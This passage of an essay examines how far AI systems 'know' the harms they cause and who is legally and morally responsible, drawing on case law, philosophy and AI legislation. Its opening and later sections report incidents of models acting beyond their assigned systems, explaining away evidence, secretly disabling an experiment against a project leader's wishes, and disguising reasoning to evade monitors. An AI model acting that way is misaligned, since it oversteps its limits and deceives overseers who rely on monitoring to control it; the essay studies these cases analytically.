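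A model may also understand a prohibition but fail to apply it a few steps later. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. The wording was the same in both cases, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the drop.

The Mythos 5 incident also shows a limit of monitoring what models write. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that read reasoning text for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, but they would have missed this incident because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled them too. Research that Rogero cites found that models trained against such monitors can learn to disguise their reasoning while they keep cheating.

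### Is "know" only shorthand?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still say that models "know" what users want only in a figurative sense. On this view, a model produces sentences about what users want in one context and exploits a test in another, but nothing connects the two the way a person's knowledge connects what she says with what she does.

Whether such a connection exists can be partly tested by checking whether the same information affects a model's answers, its plans and its efforts at concealment. Gemini's secrecy is a sign of a connection, since what it did depended on how the team would react. Another sign is that changing a single sentence inserted into the internal research model's reasoning text changed what it did. The model backed off in every replay when the sentence stated that the company was real, and in none when it stated that the internet was simulated.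 Mythos 5 provides evidence against a connection, because copies of the model recognised 79% of results as real, but the model hardly used this ability while it was working on the task.

Researchers could use representation engineering to look for an internal pattern that appears when an act goes against the instructor's wishes, check whether it is present just before a model cheats, and then strengthen or suppress it. If strengthening the pattern made the model stop cheating, the information would be connected to the model's choices but too weak to decide them. If neither change affected how often the model cheated, the model would have the information but not use it, and the sceptic would have a good case for saying that this isn't really knowledge.

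If their delivery system can answer questions, the engineers in the unforeseen shortage could try a simpler version of these checks. They could ask a separate copy of the system whether the firm would accept a route plan that left a patient without insulin, then add a plain warning about that patient to the original planning task. If the system restored the deliveries, it had lacked the information or failed to use it, and better records or reminders might prevent another death. If it kept the same routes, the firm would have to change the system's goal.

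## How far the one who carries out an act answers for its effects

Whether an AI system recognises a harm may also matter for blame, since people have long tended to judge a person who carries out an act partly by what that person knew.

Three people each kill because somebody else wants it. A courier delivers a parcel without knowing it contains a bomb. A soldier shoots prisoners on an officer's orders. A hired killer shoots a stranger for a fee.

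A courier can deliver a harmful package without knowing it. A soldier following orders knows what he is doing, but refusing may be dangerous. A hired killer also knows, could have turned the job down, and has his own reason to want the victim dead, because otherwise he won't get paid. The sender, the officer and the client are guilty in any case, but the guilt of the person who carries out the act varies.

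### The courier

In criminal law, the courier is an innocent agent and the sender is the murderer, much as if the sender had used a timer. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her to give it to the baby as medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although the nurse had ignored her instructions and the mother had never planned to use the boy.

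The nurse was innocent because the mother had deceived her, and the boy because he was too young to answer for a killing, however much he understood. The case suggests that a poisoner who told an AI agent to kill a relative would have no excuse if the agent found its own way to do it.

Someone who carries out an act can be guilty of one harm and innocent of another. A courier who delivers a bomb thinking the parcel contains cocaine is guilty of smuggling but not of the bombing.

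The doctrine of innocent agency works only if a guilty person acts through an innocent one. The mother wanted her baby dead, but nobody wanted the patient to die in the unforeseen shortage. The doctrine therefore deals well with misuse but helps little with accidents.

### The soldier

The soldier may argue that he had to obey. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission set out the principles behind the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. Under Principle IV, an order does not free a person from responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

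Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, puts more weight on what the soldier knew about the law. An order excuses him only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he didn't know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. An order to shoot prisoners almost certainly would too, but an order to shell a building that turned out to be a hospital might not.

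Courts had reasoned in a similar way long before. In 1921 a German court convicted two naval officers who had helped their U-boat commander attack lifeboats from a hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*. The commander never stood trial. The judges thought that anyone in the navy would have known the attack was illegal, so his order could reduce the officers' sentences but not excuse them.

Sometimes a person ordered to carry out an act would be killed for refusing. Dražen Erdemović, a Bosnian Croat serving in the Bosnian Serb army, helped to shoot hundreds of captives near Srebrenica in 1995. He said his superiors had told him to shoot or be killed with the victims. The appeal judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, by three votes to two, that such a threat could not fully excuse killing innocent people, though it could reduce the punishment. He was eventually sentenced to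 five years in prison. The Rome Statute, which governments adopted in 1998, does allow a defence of duress, so there is no single legal standard for how free a person must be to refuse before he can be guilty.

### The killer

The killer has neither excuse. His free choice seems so important because, as H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue in *Causation in the Law* (1959), a second person's free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the causal chain from the first person's act to the harm. Someone who drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken has burned down the forest if an ordinary breeze spreads the flames, but if a stranger pours petrol on them just as they are dying, the stranger has burned it down.

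Britain's highest court applied this principle in 2007, in *R v Kennedy*. Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The judges held that Kennedy had not committed manslaughter, because the man had freely chosen to inject himself.

On its own, the principle would seem to excuse the killer's client too. The law avoids this by treating people who procure a crime as guilty on a separate ground. In *Against Accomplice Liability*, Kaiserman (2021) quotes an English Act of 1861 under which a person who procures a serious offence can be punished "as a principal offender". Kaiserman wants to abandon accomplice liability, but any replacement would need a way to convict the client.

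Someone who only made a harm possible can still be responsible for it, even if another person freely chose to cause it. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole some jewellery. The decorator had to pay, even though the thief acted freely, because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

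This matters for the worry that calling AI agents "rogue" excuses the companies that develop them. A developer with a duty to contain its system would have no better defence than the decorator if it argued that the system broke the chain of causation by acting freely and knowingly.

### Doing and letting others do

The decorator let a thief in but didn't steal anything himself. Under some moral theories, that difference matters little. If only results matter, people seem to be just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Bernard Williams calls this idea "negative responsibility" and rejects it in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973).

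In his best-known example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives. The captain offers Jim the guest's privilege of shooting one captive, after which the others will go free. If Jim refuses, a subordinate called Pedro will shoot all 20.

Williams thinks Jim should probably shoot, but he objects to a theory that makes the answer obvious, because such a theory leaves out whose act each killing would be. If Jim refuses and Pedro shoots the 20 captives, the deaths result from Pedro's decision and purposes, and it is misleading to say that Jim has killed them through Pedro.

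One could object that this distinction would be no comfort to the 19 captives Jim might have saved. Saving them is a good reason for Jim to shoot, but he wouldn't be a murderer if he refused, and Williams's argument depends only on that.

Williams's other example is closer to AI development. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, needs a job and could have one in a weapons laboratory. If he turns it down, a keener chemist will take it and work faster. Companies sometimes similarly defend building dangerous AI by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. Under negative responsibility, a company that held back would be as responsible for its rival's disaster as for one it caused itself. If Williams is right, it would be less responsible for the rival's disaster. The company might still have a good case for going ahead, but it would have to count causing a disaster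 as worse than failing to stop one.

Williams's argument depends on Pedro having purposes of his own. A timer has none, so a person who sets one on a bomb is the one who kills. A delivery system that cuts deliveries to villages to save money is like the timer, since saving money was the firm's purpose. The system that learned to keep large hospitals stocked is a little more like Pedro, because no person had that purpose. But the comparison is limited, because people trained the system and Jim didn't train Pedro.

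### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Blaming a hired killer more does not make his client less to blame. If the two shared a fixed amount of blame, the client could reduce his guilt by hiring a second killer to help the first.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Zimmerman distinguishes being fully responsible from being solely responsible. Suppose two assassins shoot the same person at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Each is fully responsible for the death and can't use the other's presence as an excuse.

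Cases are harder when neither assassin's bullet would have killed on its own. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, examines the idea that people are responsible in proportion to how much they contributed. Kiener accepts a version of this but rejects one argument for it, that each person answers only for the part of the outcome he caused, because a death has no parts and each assassin partly caused the whole of it.

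How much each assassin contributed also depends on what it means to cause something. If it means supplying the energy that produces the result, each does less when both bullets are needed, because neither supplies enough alone. If it means making a difference, each does more when both bullets are needed, because the victim would have survived if either assassin hadn't fired. When either bullet would have been enough, neither shot made a difference. Bernstein concludes that leading theories of causation can't capture the differences that matter for judging people's contributions.

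The idea that wrongdoers share a fixed amount of blame may come partly from compensation. If a court awards a family a certain amount for a death, then the more one wrongdoer pays, the less the others owe, but one wrongdoer's guilt doesn't reduce the guilt of the others.

A company is not less to blame just because its AI was misaligned. Tucker and colleagues worry that talk of "agent activity" moves blame from the company to the model, but blaming the model would reduce the company's blame only if the total were fixed. They may still be right about how readers react, since many people do think of blame that way.

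### The responsibility gap

In every case so far, there has been someone to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. He holds that people are responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.

With ordinary products, we can use these conditions to decide whom to blame. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible, because he knew what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. The manufacturer in effect transfers control to the user by explaining in the instructions what to expect.

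A machine that keeps learning after its sale doesn't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The building's staff didn't decide to leave him there. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times would eventually be as short as possible, but there could still be long waits along the way, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

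Matthias thinks programmers are gradually becoming creators of "software organisms" whose workings they can't inspect. He doesn't think we can realistically do without such machines, so he wants morality and law to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

He also concedes, in a footnote, that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without adequate warning. This is a large concession, because most complaints about AI companies are of this kind. Critics think the companies should not have released or connected the system in that state, though nobody expects them to have predicted the particular harmful act. If a system's weights stay fixed after release, its developer can at least test the same system that customers will use.

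Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has identified them correctly, and may have bombed them because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or to frighten other soldiers. If a human pilot had done this, it would have been a war crime.

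Sparrow considers three candidates for blame.

- **The programmers.** They may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. And the more the aircraft learns and decides for itself, the more blaming them resembles blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commanding officer.** An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow thinks existing weapons are similar enough for the officer to be responsible. But if a machine really chose its own targets, the officer would be answering for a decision he didn't control.
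- **The aircraft.** Blaming something makes sense only if we could punish it, and punishment requires that it can suffer in a way that we would find morally compelling. If it turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it.

He concludes that such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. If no one can, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin.

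Sparrow assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But a hired killer is as autonomous as anyone, and his client is still guilty. Sparrow could reply that the client wanted the death, whereas the officer didn't want the prisoners bombed. But a nightclub owner who employs a doorman with a long record of violence doesn't want anyone hurt either. If the doorman breaks a customer's jaw, both men are to blame, the doorman for the blow and the owner for giving him the job.

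### Replies to the gap

Some philosophers accept that responsibility requires control but argue that the officer has it. He can't control which people the aircraft bombs, but he can control whether it flies at all, and so whether anyone faces the risk. Similarly, a roofer who throws old tiles into a busy street chooses to endanger everyone below, even though he doesn't choose whom to hit.

This seems right, and it covers most cases in which an AI system does something that the person instructing it did not foresee in detail. But it makes the officer responsible for taking a risk, not for deciding to kill those particular soldiers. If the risk was tiny and there was a good reason to take it, he may have nothing to be ashamed of. The soldiers would still have died because of what looks like a deliberate decision, and nobody would be to blame for that decision.

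Kiener thinks that such cases involve too much responsibility, if anything. He argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He adapts another example from Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be appalling for the driver to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, some assurance that he had been careful, and perhaps an apology.

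Kiener's explanation draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach but can't do it today, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The driver fully met his obligation to guard against hitting people, but the child died anyway, and the next best thing he can do is answer to the parents.

Many people can be answerable for the same AI accident. Kiener imagines that Carol writes software for a self-driving car that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. Neither choice would have caused a crash by itself, but together they do. Carol and Dan both have to answer for the crash, and so do any testers, regulators and designers who contributed. Contributing only a little may weaken a person's obligation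 to answer, but doesn't remove it.

Other philosophers disagree about the driver. David Shoemaker thinks a person answers only for what reflects his judgement, and the accident reflects nothing about how the driver thinks. But even if Kiener is right, he hasn't shown that Matthias and Sparrow are wrong, because their main concern is whether anyone deserves blame or punishment. Carol and Dan can avoid blame by showing that they were careful. A family can get an explanation from several people and still may not see a guilty person punished.

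In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to include new kinds of technology. People's practices do change, but to show that a new practice has closed the gap, one would have to show that it is fair to the people it blames.

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and it can be a relief if no human has to make them. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients might be glad to let a machine decide. This is plausible when any decision would be terrible and the machine follows a rule that people have agreed on. It doesn't apply to the villagers, because the medicine firm could simply have supplied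 them.

### Do current AI systems meet the conditions?

The three human executors differ in what they know, whether they can refuse and whether they have purposes of their own. The same questions apply to AI systems.

| Executor | Did it know? | Could it refuse? | Did it have its own purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The courier | No | Yes | Not one that needed the death |
| The soldier | Yes | Perhaps, at a cost | Perhaps only to obey |
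| The hired killer | Yes | Yes | Yes, the fee |
| The system in the unforeseen shortage | Depends on its data | Depends on its training | No, it pursued the firm's stated goal |
| The system with the learned goal | Open | Depends on its training | In a loose sense, since nobody gave it the goal |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in the simulated AI project | Very probably | Yes | Apparently |

**Knowledge.** Some systems are as uninformed as the courier. The models that diagnosed pneumonia by recognising hospitals had no information about what doctors wanted. At the other extreme, Gemini's secrecy about the experiment it disabled suggests it knew the project leader would object. Claude Mythos 5 falls between them, because it explained away evidence that its targets were real. Courts are also familiar with this kind of avoidance. A courier who hears ticking and decides not to think about it is no longer an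 innocent agent in the ordinary sense.

Current models can sometimes refuse a request, as GPT-5.5 did when its fictional employer asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting, but they don't do so reliably. Mythos 5 usually stopped when it had just read a reminder of its limits, but much less often when the reminder came a few steps earlier. A court might give a lighter sentence to a person whose self-control varied this much.

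Unlike an officer, who did not shape the character of the soldier he orders to shoot, a developer largely decides how readily its model will refuse, and may have made it more persistent because customers prefer that. If the model then fails to stop, the developer partly caused that failure. This increases the developer's blame and could reduce whatever blame the model deserves.

The agents that ran past the coin pursued a goal nobody had given them, and Gemini acted against its project leader's wishes. Sparrow thinks a fully autonomous agent must also have chosen its ends, in some sense, by reasoning from its own experience. It is unclear whether any AI system has done this, or whether many people have.

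Even a system that met all three conditions might not be a suitable target for blame. One reason is that Sparrow requires the target to be able to suffer, and nobody has established that any current system can. This requirement may be too strict, because courts punish companies, which feel nothing. But a company has money to lose and continues to exist after the fine, so the punishment gives it a reason to behave differently. With an AI model, it is harder to say what would be punished. Thousands of copies may be running at once, and the one that caused the harm may have stopped when its task ended. Developers can retrain the model, but that is more like repair than punishment.

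Answering for an act, in Kiener's sense, may be harder for a language model than its ability to explain itself and apologise at any length suggests. Its explanation may not describe what actually produced its behaviour. When the lorry driver assures the parents that he takes safety seriously, the assurance has value because he will drive differently if he means it, but an apology from one copy of a model doesn't bind the other copies.

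### Knowledge and control without blame

If an AI system knows what it is doing and could refuse, but blaming it makes no sense, the closest human comparison is a child. Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers, who can make plans and carry them out but don't fully understand the morality of what they do. He thinks their commanders don't really control them, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for the people they kill.

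Few people think a commander who arms children is less guilty because the children make their own decisions; if anything, he is guiltier. The International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga in 2012 for recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he had ordered any particular killing. His wrong was giving weapons to people who could not properly answer for using them. The same reasoning would apply to a company that gave dangerous powers to a system that could neither answer for its acts nor reliably restrain itself.

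The comparison is limited because arming children is wrong however carefully one does it, while using an AI system usually isn't wrong. The instructor's responsibility for the system's effects therefore depends largely on what he wanted and what he should have guarded against.

If the instructor wanted the harm, the system's knowledge makes no difference to his guilt. The mother in *R v Michael* would have been a murderer even if the boy had known exactly what laudanum does. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* similarly notes, in discussing robots, that the law has long dealt with people who direct others "to nefarious ends". A poisoner who uses an AI agent that understands the plan and helps anyway is as guilty as one who deceives the agent. The agent's developer might also bear some responsibility, because an agent that understood the plan had the information it needed to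 refuse.

If nobody wanted the harm, the system's knowledge can count against the developer. In the unforeseen shortage, the firm might say that none of its staff realised the villages would lose their insulin. But if the delivery system had that information, the firm could have trained it to raise an alarm, or asked it. Ignorance is a weaker excuse when the firm's own product held the answer. Critics of AI companies who insist that models know nothing are giving up this useful argument.

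A gap in responsibility remains when a careful developer could not have found the problem. The firm with the learned goal might have included remote villages in its training examples, tested the system for months and given it a way to report trouble. The system might still have learned to favour large hospitals, through a pattern that no reasonable engineer would have suspected, and recognised that a patient would die. A human dispatcher who did the same would be guilty, but the system can't be, and the developer isn't because it took every reasonable precaution.

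How often this will happen is unclear. Each published failure narrows the gap by making similar ones easier to foresee, but more capable systems may widen it by failing in new ways. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, worry about agents that already delete databases and advise patients, though many of these agents' errors are foreseeable. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can handle many of the agents' mistakes and that the harder questions begin when delegation turns into loss of control.

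When an accident is nobody's fault, someone still has to bear the cost. Matthias points out that societies already spread these costs through taxes and insurance. They can also make a company pay without proving that it was at fault. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore, presents this option alongside ordinary negligence. Under such a rule, the dead patient's family could receive compensation from a firm that had done nothing wrong.

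## When a foreseeable side effect counts as fault in law

Most victims who go to court still have to prove that somebody was at fault. Fault has several grades, of which deliberate harm is the most serious. An unwanted side effect can fall under any of the lesser grades, or it may not count as fault at all.

### Four states of mind

The American Law Institute, a society of judges, lawyers and legal scholars, published the Model Penal Code, a criminal code for American states to copy, in 1962. Many have adopted parts of it. Older statutes used words such as "malice" and "wantonness" without settled meanings. The Code replaced them with four states of mind.

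| Level | The person's state of mind about the harm | Offence if somebody dies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is their conscious aim | Murder |
| Knowledge | They are aware that it is practically certain | Murder |
| Recklessness | They consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Manslaughter, or murder if they show extreme indifference to human life |
| Negligence | They should have been aware of such a risk | Negligent homicide |

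Criminal recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so a lapse that makes someone liable for damages is often too minor to be a crime.

Under the Code, killing someone as a practically certain side effect is murder, just as killing on purpose is, unless the killer had a legal justification. Foot took a similar view of the merchants who sold poisonous cooking oil. But an accomplice must generally have the purpose of promoting the crime, so a developer who merely knows that some customers will be poisoners does not become their accomplice.

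The poisoner acted with purpose. In the foreseen shortage, the managers knew that the villages would lose their deliveries, but their guilt depends on whether they believed anyone would die. If they knew of a patient with no other source of insulin, they were practically certain that somebody would die. If they thought that patients would probably find insulin elsewhere, they were reckless, because they took a risk and saving a few months was hardly a good enough reason. Their lack of ill will would not excuse them in either case.

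The unforeseen shortage can be negligence at most, because nobody at the firm thought of it. A prosecutor would have to show that overlooking it was a gross failure, perhaps because the firm supplied medicines that people die without and never checked which places the new plan dropped. With the learned goal, the firm was negligent only if a reasonable firm would have noticed what was missing from the training examples. All of this assumes that the firm had a legal duty to keep supplying the villages, for instance under a contract, since criminal law rarely punishes people for failing to help.

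The Code also treats people as knowing something if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is false. This rule could apply to the managers of a company like Critch and Russell's X-corp, who keep putting off finding out whether their product hurts its users.

### Weighing a precaution against the harm

Civil courts deal with negligence far more often than criminal courts do. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was at fault if

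*B < P × L*

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose that the medicine firm's new routes have a 5% chance of causing one death, which a court would value at $5 million. The expected harm is $250,000. Repairing the system would cost $200,000 and remove the danger. Alternatively, the firm could spend $10,000 to have a pharmacist read the list of dropped villages and restore the most urgent deliveries, which would reduce the chance of a death to 1%.

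| Precaution | Cost | Chance of a death | Expected harm avoided | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, if no check is possible | $200,000 | From 5% to 0 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Check | $10,000 | From 5% to 1% | $200,000 | Yes |
| Repair as well as the check | $200,000 | From 1% to 0 | $50,000 | No |

Under this test, a side effect can be foreseeable without being anyone's fault. A firm that pays for the check has done enough, even though it knows a patient may still die.

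Clatterbuck and colleagues offered no general threshold for an acceptable risk. Hand's formula supplies one in principle, but courts rarely have the numbers it requires, and for a new kind of AI system nobody may know P even roughly. The formula can also give appalling answers. If a delay would cost the firm $6 million and launching had a 90% chance of killing one patient, the expected harm would be only $4.5 million, so the launch would not count as negligent, a result few juries would accept. The formula is also a poor guide to disasters on the scale of the paperclip story, because the worst of them would leave nobody alive to sue and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

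Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so developers may be liable even if they couldn't have predicted exactly what their system would do. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Britain's highest court held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, the firm in the learned-goal case might be liable even if it couldn't have foreseen that its system would favour large hospitals, as long as it could have foreseen that training on unrepresentative examples might leave some patients without medicine.

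### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on the state of mind of whoever caused the harm. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that people could escape such rules by using a program that has no intentions. They compare AI programs to agents in the legal sense, who act on behalf of a principal, here the person or company using the program. They argue that these principals should answer for the risks this use creates, and that those who design or train a program, or host it for others, should also answer for their part.

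Ayres and Balkin propose two methods that judges already use for companies and for people whose thoughts are hard to prove.

- **Ascribed intention.** Courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
- **Objective standards.** Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design, maintain and use an AI program should have to meet a standard of reasonable care. Where the rule for humans is already stricter, as it is for financial advisers who must put their clients first, the same rule should apply to AI.

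Their general principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with a machine.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the model was reckless. They compare the model to a badly designed product, not to a careless journalist. In their view, its designers should have to choose training material with reasonable care, test the model, filter its output and keep the safeguards up to date. The designers should also guard against foreseeable misuse, because any reasonable designer knows that some people will use the model to defame others. A user who sets out to defame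 a public figure and publishes the result does have intentions, so the ordinary rules apply to that user.

One could object that the law considers speakers' states of mind because people would be afraid to speak if every honest mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. This is true of the program, but a company that fears lawsuits may train its model to refuse all questions about politicians, including those with true and useful answers. Ayres and Balkin also consider the interests of people who receive information, but argue that these would not justify asking about the state of mind of a program that has none. Their standard of reasonable care would limit the problem if courts count needless refusals as a harm.

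Their proposal about ascribed intention goes further than the rule they cite for it. That rule, from the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of the law of civil wrongs, treats people as having desired a result if they know it is certain or "substantially certain", whereas a foreseeable result may be quite unlikely. In its later summary, the Institute also warns against applying the rule to harm that is only statistically predictable. A developer with millions of users can be almost sure that one of them will come to harm, just as a builder of skyscrapers can expect that a worker will eventually fall, but the law treats neither as wanting it. The rule is meant for harm to a particular person or a small local group, and the patients in the foreseen shortage fit that description quite well.

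Ascribing intention this broadly also blurs the distinction between means and side effects. The imaginary paperclip maker that cut a phone line would count as intending to stop its neighbour's emergency call if that result was foreseeable. This may be a convenient fiction for awarding compensation, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know whether the system would try to disable the neighbour's mobile phone next.

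### Offences that require a guilty mind

The main objection to Ayres and Balkin is that some offences require a state of mind that nobody had. America's chief law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission. An AI agent might break into a company's server while working on an innocent task, without anyone at its developer wanting this or knowing about it. Neither innocent agency nor the rules on superior orders would supply the missing intent, because no one with a guilty mind sent the agent or gave it orders.

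Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the developer took reasonable care. That seems fair if the victim wants compensation. In a prosecution, however, this test could convict a careless developer of a crime that requires intent, and the Model Penal Code's four levels of culpability are meant to keep carelessness and intent separate. The objection has much less force in the two applications that Ayres and Balkin work out in detail, defamation and copyright, because these are mainly civil matters.

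*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead proposes letting courts weigh a set of factors and treat some AI conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular legal rule, without recognising the AI as a legal person. It draws on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. If an agent looked for another way into a server after someone had blocked its first attempt, that would presumably count towards intention, as it would under Bratman's theory. But a court would still need a reason to attribute the program's intention to a human being, which is the difficult step when the penalty is prison.

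Another response focuses on the agent's conduct before any harm occurs. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to become increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if humans did them, and want developers to design agents that obey human laws. Such an agent could refuse to break into the server even if no one would be guilty of the break-in.

Legislators can also create offences based on a state of mind people do have, such as recklessness in releasing an agent that is likely to hack. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Its supporters argue that liability would give companies more reason to combat attacks by rogue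 agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal penalties would be harder to defend for companies that were merely unlucky than for companies that ignored a known danger.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

A company that avoids criminal guilt may still face a claim for damages, and might argue that its AI acted by itself. California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) has banned this defence since 1 January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the person suing may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, had in mind cases where AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The state Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes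 to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*.

The ban still lets companies contest liability for what their systems do. *California Code, Civil Code*, as published by FindLaw, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The ban also leaves in place an older rule that people are responsible for their wilful acts and for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes this rule in its analysis of the bill.

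In the learned-goal case, the firm could not defend itself in California by saying that the system had come to favour large hospitals on its own. It could still argue that no reasonable firm would have found the problem. If the family of the poisoner's victim sued the chatbot's developer, the developer could point to the poisoner's fault. Courts may have some trouble separating permitted evidence about causation from the forbidden defence, because "our system did something no one could have predicted" could be read as either.

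At least in civil cases, AB 316 directly addresses the worry that calling an agent "rogue" protects the company behind it. It doesn't require anyone to decide whether the agent had intentions, or whether the harm came from misuse or misalignment.

### Foreseeable misuse and defective software in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the word "misuse" more broadly than writers on AI risk usually do. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems. The definition does not require intent to harm, so it covers a doctor who uses a tool designed for adults on a child because no other tool is available. It also covers a poisoner who uses a chatbot to find out a fatal dose, if developers could reasonably expect someone to do this.

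Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, their providers will have to assess the dangers of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take suitable measures against them. This duty applies even if no user is malicious. A clear warning may be enough for a well-meaning doctor but would only help a poisoner, so the choice of precautions depends partly on the user's intent.

The AI Act doesn't itself give victims a right to compensation, but the EU's product liability directive, revised in 2024, does. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused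 their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to the harm too hard to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

This could help the family in the learned-goal case even if the medicine firm had been careful. The firm might still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the firm controlled the system. That is harder than showing reasonable care, because the firm is judged against the best knowledge available anywhere rather than what a sensible firm would have known. Some countries may exclude the defence.

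Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company whose servers an AI agent damages would need another legal route. The EU had planned a separate AI liability directive for claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate about who is responsible, including when a system causes harm during testing, before anyone sells it. The directive is poorly suited to those cases because it covers products on the market.

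### Unintended actions in the SAFE AI Act

Members of the US Congress have proposed rules aimed more directly at harm that a developer did not want. On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act). Jacobs promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could still adopt stronger protections.

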